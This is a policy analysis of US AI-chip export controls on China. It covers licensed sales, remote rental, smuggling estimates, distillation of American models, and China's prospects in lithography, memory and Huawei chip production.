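American companies would have more chips even without the controls, because they have more money. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. The Chinese companies also have fewer staff. Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If Chinese laboratories already have all the chips they can afford, lifting the controls would shorten the lag only by making chips cheaper. If they would have twice as much computing power without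 the controls, then by the formula the controls have added 3.25 months, and the lag would otherwise be about four months instead of seven. If they would have four times as much, the controls have added 6.5 months, and China would otherwise be almost level.

The export controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, since Tencent said it had money for chips that it could not buy. But they probably don't explain the whole lag, because the minutes of DeepSeek's investor meeting suggest that the company was short of money as well as chips. This evidence suggests that the controls set China back by perhaps a few months, with a wide margin of error.

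The controls also speed up American AI a little, because chip factories cannot meet demand and a chip that does not go to China usually goes to an American customer. Without the controls, Chinese laboratories with plenty of chips might have felt less need to copy American models or find more efficient methods. In that case, the extra chips would have shortened the lag by less than the formula implies.

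Even the effect of the November rule on remote access could be hard to detect. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent two-fifths of their computing power abroad. If the leading Chinese laboratories lost that share and could not replace it, the American advantage in computing power would rise from 16 to about 27 times, and the formula predicts that the lag would grow by about two and a half months. The lag grew by more than that between July and December 2025, when Chinese companies could still rent abroad.

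## How Chinese developers reach American chips and models

Chinese developers get a great deal of American technology by several routes, some of which Washington could close by changing a rule, although sceptics argue that nobody can wall off a technology as widespread as AI. The Institute for Progress estimates China's 2026 supply of AI computing power at the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Chips rented abroad provide nearly a quarter of the supply and smuggled chips a further fifth, Hindustan Times reports. The rest comes from Chinese factories and lawful purchases.

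The other routes are harder to compare, because each has its own unit:

| Route | Size | Who gives the figure | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales | 879,868 chips approved, very few delivered by July | House Foreign Affairs Committee, Commerce Department | Washington or Beijing |
| Chips just under the legal limits | more than a million graphics cards in 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Washington |
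| Renting abroad | 23 percent of China's computing power | Institute for Progress | Washington, if data centres identify their customers |
| Smuggling | about 20 percent | Institute for Progress | nobody completely |
| Distillation | nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude | Anthropic | American AI companies, in part |
| Published models and papers | no count | | nobody, after publication |

### Sales that Washington permits

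Between December 2025 and May 2026, sellers asked to ship 3.4 million advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved about a quarter of them, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November. Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, and more than 30 percent of the total was for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so full delivery would have given China the equivalent of nearly a fifth of its 2026 supply.

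Hardly any of these chips seem to have arrived. Mathur notes in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the committee's data still listed large orders for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as "not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the committee that "very few" H200s had gone to China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Beijing did much of the blocking itself. It stopped H200s at the border to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Hindustan Times reports that a large number of H200s are said to be in Hong Kong, and that Beijing could let them in gradually. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account unless most of them arrived there after July.

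Lawful sales used to matter more. China imported almost $18 billion worth of the weaker H20 chip, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before Washington blocked it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Washington can close this route at any time by refusing licences. This would cost little at the moment because American AI companies cannot get enough chips, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out.

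Chips just below the legal limits are harder to control. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI in 2026. These cards are made for games and design work, and they usually lack the fast connections that let thousands of chips train one model together, so they are more useful for running models than for training them. Washington could lower the limit, but Chinese companies could then buy the best chip still allowed, and each reduction would restrict more ordinary computers.

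Officials also left gaps when they drafted the rules. Asia Times reported in September that the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker had exported Nvidia's most advanced chips, because the blacklist did not bar it from doing so. These exports involved no smuggling, and a change to the blacklist rules would end them.

### Chips for rent

Renting computing power remotely was the largest route, and it also depended mostly on policy. Before the November rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress expected China's rented computing power to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, or nearly a third of the total. About two-thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, according to a study by the investment bank Natixis reported in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*.

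ChinaTalk estimated in April that rented chips made up more than a third of China's supply. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published a week after the rule came out, uses a new model and lowers the estimate to roughly a fifth. But rented chips tend to sit in much bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they account for a third of the computing power that China can use to train its most advanced models.

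ChinaTalk thinks that closing the route would add six months to the American lead. This looks high. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that each halving of Chinese laboratories' computing power would add 3.25 months, so losing a third of it would add about two. To fall another six months behind, they would have to lose nearly three-quarters. One or two companies might lose that much. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, while Zhipu (Z.ai) and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to adapt to its chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, which the smaller laboratories lack.

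The rule began to have an effect before anyone had to apply for a licence under it. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to press reports collected in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Bankers are reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that was going to serve ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

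Chinese developers are now looking elsewhere. Moonshot has asked at least one European data centre about renting clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly to run its models. A consultant quoted in Hindustan Times thinks middlemen may be able to lease computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan. However, the threshold of about 750 H100s applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, and 8,000 Blackwell chips are far above it. Natixis says that deals in Japan are already under review and that ByteDance's data centres in Finland may be covered too. A Chinese company would need a licence, a cluster below the threshold, or a data centre operator that did not know or care who the customer was.

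Renting is easier to police than smuggling because a large cluster stays in one building and has a known owner who bills customers every month. The remaining gaps are again matters of policy. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects the government to fix this. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and has not said how it will decide them. ChinaTalk also reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, and that the Commerce Department, which has to enforce the rule, had been accused of stalling action against smugglers.

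Much of the cost falls on Southeast Asia. Natixis estimates that Chinese companies own or rent 32 percent of the working data-centre capacity in the four countries, and more than 45 percent in Malaysia and Thailand. Borrowers have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans for data centres in the region since 2023, and local banks are the largest known lenders. A debt-funded cluster of Nvidia's B200 chips has to be rented out about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs, so losing one big Chinese tenant can make it unprofitable. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that most analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most.

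### Smuggling and the test in Malaysia

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. First it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations said had gone missing from lawful supply chains, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Then it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers inside China by what each one probably sold. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and the second about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate is about a third of the computing power China had at the time.

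The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The known allegations add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If they cover 80 percent of all smuggling, the total would be 350,000, and if they cover 10 percent, it would be 2.8 million, before adjusting for false allegations or chips that never reached China. Epoch's best guess is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

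Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took part of its second method from the CNAS study.

Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of Epoch's total for known allegations. In one, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). The other concerns Megaspeed, which C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes as reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg's reporting suggested that Megaspeed's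 Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. If undetected smuggling is equally concentrated, investigators could greatly reduce it by stopping a few companies. But large schemes may just attract more attention, and smuggling by small dealers would be much harder to stop.

Malaysia is a rough test of enforcement. In 2025 the US threatened to restrict chip shipments there. On 14 July Malaysia began requiring permits and 30 days' notice for exports of advanced American AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). China's recorded imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent, 80,000 Hours reports.

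The permit rule probably does not explain all of such a large fall. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the rule applies only where the chips might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, so it was unclear how far it would affect ordinary sales to Chinese technology companies. The rule also did not bind Singapore, whose exports are included in the figure. Traders may have reacted more to the threat from Washington and the extra scrutiny than to the wording of the rule. Washington also allowed H20 sales again that month, which Epoch thinks reduced demand for smuggled chips, at least at first.

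Some of the trade may also have moved to other countries. The November rule's licence requirements for Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil show that officials saw a risk there, but not that smugglers had moved there after July 2025. Chinese developers could also rent servers that stayed in Malaysia and train models on them, which was the simplest substitute for smuggling. The 80 percent fall in recorded imports is good evidence that a government under pressure can shrink a visible trade within months, but Chinese developers may have lost much less than 80 percent of the computing power involved.

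Better checks on where chips are would help. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten methods that could be in use within about a year. It rates visits by inspectors as highly effective but expensive, though prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants deceived an inspector. Another option is to ask a buyer at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips, which is difficult for a buyer who has already sold them.

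The cheapest of the methods they rate highly uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × (reply time in milliseconds) / 2

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow response proves nothing by itself, since networks are often slow, but inspectors can use it to decide where to look. The method cannot track a chip that is offline in a crate or a warehouse. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track its chips, and the Chip Security Act would require a means of tracking.

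A chip can be where its licence says and still be used by a prohibited customer, so location checks have to be combined with customer checks. Someone also has to investigate any alarms. Avellar and Grunewald think that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2027 would leave it short of resources, and they propose accredited private auditors.

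Some smuggling would continue despite these measures, and no check will recover the chips already in China. Those chips will help Chinese developers less each year as they age.

### Copying through the front door

Distillation requires answers from an American model but no imported American chips. Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

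These figures count requests and do not measure how much developers learned from the answers. The twelvefold rise may reflect better detection as well as more copying, and all the figures come from a company that wants Congress to outlaw the practice. Kyle Chan told Congress in April, before the September count, that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress, since American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers.

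American companies can make copying harder by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding their models' reasoning and warning each other about copying campaigns. But a company that sells answers to the public has to give them to people it does not know, and stricter identity checks would also put off honest customers. One company with weak defences is also enough for copying to continue. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company turned to Google's and Meta's models as it became harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

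CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats distillation as part of China's response to the chip controls. But distillation still requires chips, because a developer has to train a large model on the answers it collects.

### A late model and a feared delay

The defences against distillation and the November rule came close enough together to provide a second test. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, its next leading model, in November but did not. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its computing power abroad. In that case, its next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. Reuters reported both stories from anonymous sources, and The Business Times carried them.

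The November rule can't have done much to make GLM-5.5 miss its release date. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February to get a licence. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation, and expected the rule to push the release into 2027. Chan gave VOA a reason to expect those defences to cause delays before the rule does. Distillation helps mostly in post-training, so losing it slows the next update, while losing rented chips hurts the long initial training of the model after that.

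Z.ai might have been late even without the rule, because GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which the company released in late November. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that shortages of computing power had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year, well before the rule. Moonshot's longer gap is only a forecast, and it assumes that the company loses all its overseas capacity. That will not happen if the bureau grants licences or Moonshot rents from another provider.

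If Moonshot released a model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Its average lag behind the American leaders would therefore grow by only three months, provided each new model were as far behind on its release date as before. The lag would grow by more if the new models were also weaker.

DeepSeek may provide a rough comparison with Moonshot. It is training its next leading model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to people familiar with the matter. American companies' defences against distillation affect both laboratories, but the loss of rented Nvidia chips should hurt Moonshot more. If V5 is good and arrives on time while Kimi K4 is late, the rule will be a likely reason. A late V5 would be harder to interpret, because training on unfamiliar chips can also cause delays.

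For now, company budgets are better evidence of the rule's effect than release dates. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target for data-centre capacity, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Companies that expected to get around the rule easily would have little reason to redirect billions to slower chips that are also in short supply. But the three companies have not settled the amounts, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

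### What anyone can download

Chip rules cannot close the last route, because published papers and model weights are files that anyone can copy. A company that withdraws a model even a day after publishing it cannot remove the copies that others have already saved.

Open-weight releases now carry less American technology to China than one might expect, because the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, while Google's open model Gemma 4 has 31 billion. It also reports that American models' share of downloads from platforms such as Hugging Face fell from 60 percent to 16 percent in four years. Washington could forbid American companies to publish strong models, but the ban would restrict the smaller share of downloads and give developers abroad another reason to choose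 Chinese models.

Chinese laboratories also learn from each other's published models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March. It describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. American export controls affect this only by limiting the chips on which people train and run the models.

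Chinese developers also get useful ideas from American research papers, which they would lose if American laboratories stopped publishing. American developers would lose some too if China responded in kind. Chinese researchers' share at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, was as much as half in 2022, according to Chan.

Keeping a model private delays the people who want it, but some more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey 2026) assumes that a group finds substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of *λ* per year, so the chance that it has one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*). The baseline assumes a rate of 0.95 for well-resourced adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as people who maintain software. After a year, 61 percent of the adversaries have an equivalent model, compared with 50 percent of the defenders. Commey does not conclude that companies should publish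 everything, since publication also helps small-time criminals who would otherwise have no equivalent. But a Chinese laboratory that can distil, rent and download has more substitutes than almost anyone, so the order that cut off every foreigner from Anthropic's best models in June probably delayed hospitals and software firms in allied countries more than it delayed DeepSeek.

Even a model that anyone can download needs chips to run. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V4 takes up 1,600 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 of them just to hold one copy. A university can get that many, but a country that wants to run hundreds of thousands of copies at once needs millions of chips, which it has to buy, rent, smuggle or make.

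## How soon China could make the chips it is denied

Chinese factories already make AI chips, mainly for Huawei, but they use imported machines. Within a few years they may supply most of the AI chips that Chinese companies buy. China will take much longer to make the machines itself, and until it can, foreign governments will have some control over how many chips it produces.

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Factories print many processors at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, cut it into pieces called dies, and discard the ones that do not work. China is short of usable memory, factory capacity and the machines that print the finest patterns, and the scarcest of these limits its output. In 2025 the limit seems to have been memory. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million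 processor dies that year but would complete only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips because it lacked memory.

### The machines that print chips

Engineers label generations of chips in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the state-backed company that makes Huawei's processors, produces its most advanced chips at about 7 nanometres. TSMC began making such chips in 2018 and has now reached 2 nanometres.

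SMIC prints its chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Its best machines, immersion scanners, hold a layer of water over the wafer to focus the light more sharply. To draw lines finer than one exposure allows, SMIC splits the pattern over several exposures and lines them up. This makes each wafer slower and more expensive to produce, and every extra exposure can spoil a chip. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine can print the same pattern in one exposure. An official of the Korean chip industry association, interviewed in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, called EUV "effectively indispensable" below 7 nanometres.

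China has a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Jacobs' *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that its builders used parts from second-hand ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of which they bought at online auctions. The prototype produces EUV light but had not printed a wafer by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Two Chinese teams are also developing light sources. One team's source converts 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light and would need to convert about 5.5 percent to be commercially viable. The other team's source has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production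 machines deliver about 600.

News since then has not changed this much. In October a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the prototype falls far short of what a factory needs. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. The same month Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to the Russian site iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

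China is closer to making its own immersion DUV machines. In July The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started production. "Mass production" overstates the scale, since Tom's Hardware reports a plan for about five machines this year and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers about 130 in a typical year. The first Chinese machines will go to chipmakers for testing, and many of their critical parts still come from Japan.

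The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates when Chinese lithography machines will produce chips in commercial quantities. The project, a research group known for its scenario AI 2027, measured how long each step took ASML and its customers, then added that time to a comparable Chinese starting point. For example, TSMC began 5-nanometre production with EUV in 2020, 23 years after an American EUV consortium was founded in 1997. If China's effort began in earnest with an industrial plan in 2015, the same interval ends in 2038. The project also matched China's current prototypes to old ASML machines and counted forward from there.

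| Milestone in China | Counting from the start of the industry's effort | Counting from today's prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre chips from Chinese immersion DUV machines | 2032 to 2038 | 2033 to 2036 |
| 5-nanometre chips from Chinese EUV machines | 2038 to 2044 | 2037 to 2039 |

One company's history is a weak basis for a forecast, but the method can be tested on a step China has already taken. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, 13 years after its first krypton fluoride laser machine, an older type. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE sold its first krypton fluoride machine in 2011, so the method would have predicted a Chinese immersion machine in 2024. Prototypes went to factories for testing in 2025, and production began in 2026. Counting from SMEE's founding in 2002 instead gives a prediction of 2018. By either measure, China took longer than ASML.

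China could still go faster from here. It knows which approaches worked for ASML, it has hired former ASML engineers, and it can spend state money without waiting for a business case. But its suppliers have much less experience than ASML's had. Chinese companies make less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings that even the older DUV machines require. UBS expects China to produce immersion DUV machines in volume within two to five years but to have no viable alternative to EUV within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. UBS's date for DUV is earlier than the AI Futures Project's partly because it is for building the machines, while the AI Futures Project's is for using them to make 7-nanometre chips at scale.

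### Memory and factory capacity

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary computer memory. High-bandwidth memory is harder to make because it requires stacking memory chips and connecting them vertically. Hindustan Times reports that CXMT has started producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* puts CXMT's yield, or share of usable chips, at 20 to 30 percent for the improved version, HBM3E, compared with around 70 percent for the market leader, SK Hynix. At 20 percent, CXMT has to make five stacks to get one that works, compared with fewer than one and a half for SK Hynix.

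Chinese companies are short of this memory now, despite stockpiling it before the controls of December 2024. Reuters' sources said chipmakers were buying it through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price. Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent.

The memory shortage could ease sooner than the shortage of printing machines. If CXMT raised its yield from 20 to 70 percent, it would get three and a half times as much usable memory from the same production lines. Alibaba's chip subsidiary and Cambricon are already testing CXMT's HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

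SMIC also has to discard much of what it makes. In July 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) put SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres below 50 percent and TSMC's at 90 percent. The lack of EUV does not fully explain this difference, because TSMC also started its 7-nanometre production with immersion DUV machines. SMIC has less experience, and the export controls also cover advanced tools for depositing, etching and measuring materials. If SMIC matched TSMC's yield, it would get nearly twice as many working chips from each wafer.

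Producing more wafers is harder, because SMIC cannot freely buy the machines it needs. Hindustan Times describes its capacity as limited and its expansion as slow. The Match Act, as introduced in April, would ban foreign companies from servicing machines already installed at SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese firms. This could reduce China's current chip output, whereas controls on new machines only slow how fast that output grows. Chinese factories have prepared for a ban by using independent engineers and grey-market parts.

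### How Huawei's output compares with Nvidia's

In December 2025 McGuire forecast how much AI computing power Huawei would produce. He made generous assumptions about how many chips it could make, including double the highest public estimate for 2025, and compared the result with Nvidia's output:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chips | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia's AI chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
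| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In McGuire's middle scenario, Huawei makes half as many chips each year, and its share falls to 1 percent in 2027. Huawei's share falls even though its chip count grows faster than Nvidia's, because each new Nvidia chip is so much more powerful than the last. In 2027 Huawei would make two-fifths as many chips as Nvidia, so a share of 2 percent implies that the average Nvidia chip is about 20 times as powerful as the average Huawei chip. McGuire took these performance gains from the two companies' published plans, and delays at Nvidia would narrow the gap.

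McGuire adds that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. His figures support this. A hundred times Huawei's 2025 production of 800,000 chips is 80 million, which is 20 times the 4 million in the table. Those 4 million chips equal 2 percent of Nvidia's output, so 80 million would equal 40 percent. The claim is less striking than it sounds, because his forecast already includes a fivefold increase from 2025.

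Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, compared the performance of Chinese and Western chips and found that Chinese designers had been catching up. In 2018 the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one. By mid-2025 Nvidia's B200 was three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. The speed at which Chinese chips move data in and out of memory had grown by 24 percent a year since 2017, compared with 13 percent for other chips. Blablová and Rahman thought China could draw level on this measure as soon as the next generation of chips, but their own figures suggest a longer wait. The B200 moves 8 terabytes a second, 2.5 times as much as the 910C's 3.2. At those growth rates, China would need log(2.5) / log(1.24/1.13), or about ten years, to close the gap.

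McGuire expects the gap in speed to widen again. By a different measure, he put it at about fivefold in late 2025 and expects it to reach seventeenfold by late 2027. SMIC has been stuck at about 7 nanometres, and Nvidia released its last 7-nanometre AI chip in 2020. Huawei has probably already made most of the design improvements possible at that size, so the gap could widen despite the past trend.

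Huawei has responded with LogicFolding, a method that stacks circuits so that signals travel shorter distances. The company already uses it in a phone processor and says it will match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre chip by 2031. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area, but SMIC still has to print every layer, so the method could give Huawei better chips without doing much to ease SMIC's capacity shortage.

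UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. This does not necessarily contradict McGuire, because a market share can rise without any increase in production. For example, if China had 40 domestic processors and 60 foreign ones and then lost all but four of the foreign ones, the domestic share would rise to 91 percent, but China would have only 44 processors instead of 100.

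### Training on Huawei chips

Chinese companies can train good models on Chinese chips, though few have done so. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) says that Zhipu relied entirely on Chinese chips for GLM-5, which came out early in 2026 and was good at coding.

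DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on Huawei's chips, which is easier than training on them because fewer chips have to work together. Developers complained that Huawei's software crashed often and was poorly documented. Huawei sent engineers to help large customers move their code from Nvidia's platform. If DeepSeek succeeds in training V5 on Huawei chips, that will show that the chips and software are good enough for a leading model, but not that China can make enough chips to supply an industry building such models.

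### Whether the controls sped China up

China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. It founded SMEE in 2002 to develop DUV machines. The Cipher Brief, citing the American chip industry, reports that the state has committed well over $150 billion to semiconductors for 2014 to 2030. China's 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, listed EUV lithography as a goal.

The Chinese toolmakers had trouble finding customers. SMEE earned about $50 million from its krypton fluoride machine, then dropped it because so few factories wanted it. As long as a Chinese factory could buy from ASML, it had no good reason to risk its output on a worse machine. The controls removed that option for many purchases. Chinese factories bought about 10 percent of their equipment from Chinese suppliers in 2022 and 35 percent by 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing now requires them to buy at least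 half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

The timing fits Castro's argument that the controls are building up a competitor, but does not prove it. Beijing was also setting targets and handing out money in those years, and it might have forced factories to buy Chinese equipment anyway. The history of one immersion scanner is better evidence. Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and the AI Futures Project reports that Huawei responded by supporting Chinese toolmakers. One of them was SiCarrier, founded in 2021, whose subsidiary Yuliangsheng built the scanner that SMIC began testing in 2025. Yuliangsheng's engineers now work for the company that makes China's first production machines. Without the American action against Huawei, the scanner would probably have come later.

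China has made the slowest progress in lithography, where it most needs it. Chinese suppliers provided more than 40 percent of etching and deposition tools in 2025 but only 18 percent of lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and packaging. In March SMIC's co-founder and the heads of several other Chinese chip companies described the country's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak".

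The two main types of control also affect Chinese chipmakers in opposite ways. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on advanced tools keeps SMIC from making enough chips to supply them. As a result, Huawei has more orders than it can fill. A ban on chips alone would probably speed up China's self-sufficiency much more.

### Why Beijing refuses the H200

When Washington offered China the H200, Beijing kept protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition, as the controls had done. Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026) gives four possible reasons. Beijing wants to build a domestic chip industry even if Chinese AI models are worse in the meantime. It does not trust Washington, which had banned the H20 after Chinese companies came to rely on it. It may think Chinese companies can manage with domestic chips. It cares more about using AI throughout the economy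 than about having the best model.

When Beijing discouraged purchases of the weaker H20 chip in 2025, McGuire thought it was almost certainly bargaining for better chips. But that December Beijing was offered a better chip and turned it down too. Bargaining is now a weak explanation unless Beijing is holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

China gives up a lot of computing power by refusing the H200. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than a year of its own chip production could until 2028 or 2029. Brookings compares the decision to China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard, which it kept out of domestic payments for years while its own network, UnionPay, improved. Mastercard processed its first domestic payment there only in 2024. The comparison is weaker for chips because UnionPay mainly needed time and customers, which Beijing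 could provide. Beijing can guarantee Huawei customers too, but that does not give China the knowledge to build an EUV machine.

### What studies can show

The best evidence would come from comparing Chinese companies that lost access to American technology with similar ones that did not. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) as suggesting that decoupling led Chinese firms to replace foreign technology with their own. Jin and colleagues' own study looked for a response in open AI software.

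Researchers counted how often developers copied AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in the weeks around four American policy announcements between 2022 and 2024. Three were export controls, and the fourth was a law subsidising American chipmaking. After the announcements, weekly copies of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The difference amounts to one extra copy per project about every eight weeks.

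The classification is crude because Jin and colleagues could not see where developers were. They counted any copy made before 6 p.m. as Chinese and any later one as American. GitHub's records use universal time, so the "Chinese" group also includes most of Europe's working day and the morning on the American east coast. In addition, DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the last announcement, which would have drawn attention to open models even without new controls.

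The same study found that Chinese researchers published more papers on saving computing power after October 2022, compared with American researchers. This is what one would expect if they were short of chips. But the study compared the number of these papers rather than their share of all AI papers, and Chinese researchers were publishing more AI papers of every kind. Neither result measures whether China got better at making chips.

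The evidence on American suppliers is also mixed. Federal Reserve economists found that export controls had reduced suppliers' revenue. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion when Washington blocked sales of its H20 chip to China, and Applied Materials expects to lose $600 million to $710 million in Chinese revenue this financial year. Yet toolmakers' sales boomed at first, because Chinese factories bought whatever they still could. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that each toolmaker it examined more than doubled the share of its revenue from Chinese state-owned companies between 2022 and 2024.

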